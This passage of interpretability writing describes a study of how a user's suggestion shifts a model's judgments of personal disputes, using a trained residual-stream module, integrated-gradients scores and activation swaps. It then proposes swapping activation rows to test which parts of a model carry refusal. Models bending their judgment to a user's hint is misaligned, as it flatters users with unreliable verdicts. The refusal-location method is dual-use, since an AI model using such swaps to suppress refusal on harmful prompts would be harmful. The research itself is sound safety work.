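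All of these tests change the model, so a claim about where the original model computes refusal needs a further step. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, use a successful edit to generate hypotheses, which they then test in the unedited model. They studied how models judge personal disputes when the user suggests that the person telling the story is in the wrong.

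One study trained a small module that changes the residual stream midway through the model, so that the model's predictions without a suggestion match its predictions with it, and vice versa. The study then used integrated gradients (IG) to score the module's change at each token, and checked the scores by removing some of the changes one at a time. The median correlation between a change's score and the effect of removing it was 0.58 in a Gemma model and 0.68 in a distilled DeepSeek model. Using only the size of the change, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.53, so the IG scores added information but were far from exact.

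The highest scores were often at the words of the question and at filler tokens such as spaces and punctuation. A trained module could have created a route through these tokens that the model doesn't normally use. To check this, Im and colleagues removed the module and swapped the model's own activations at these positions between the two prompts. They concluded that, in the model itself, the question and filler tokens carry a substantial part of the suggestion's influence. This doesn't rule out that other tokens carry some of it too.

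The same approach could test the rows in a refusal edit. A researcher could run the unedited model on a harmful prompt, but replace the selected rows' outputs with their outputs on the matched harmless prompt. If the model then complied, and similar swaps in random rows from the same layers had no effect, the selected rows would carry information that the model uses to refuse. If it still refused, the selected rows might play no part in refusal, or other rows might make up for them. Swapping several sets of rows at once would help to tell which.
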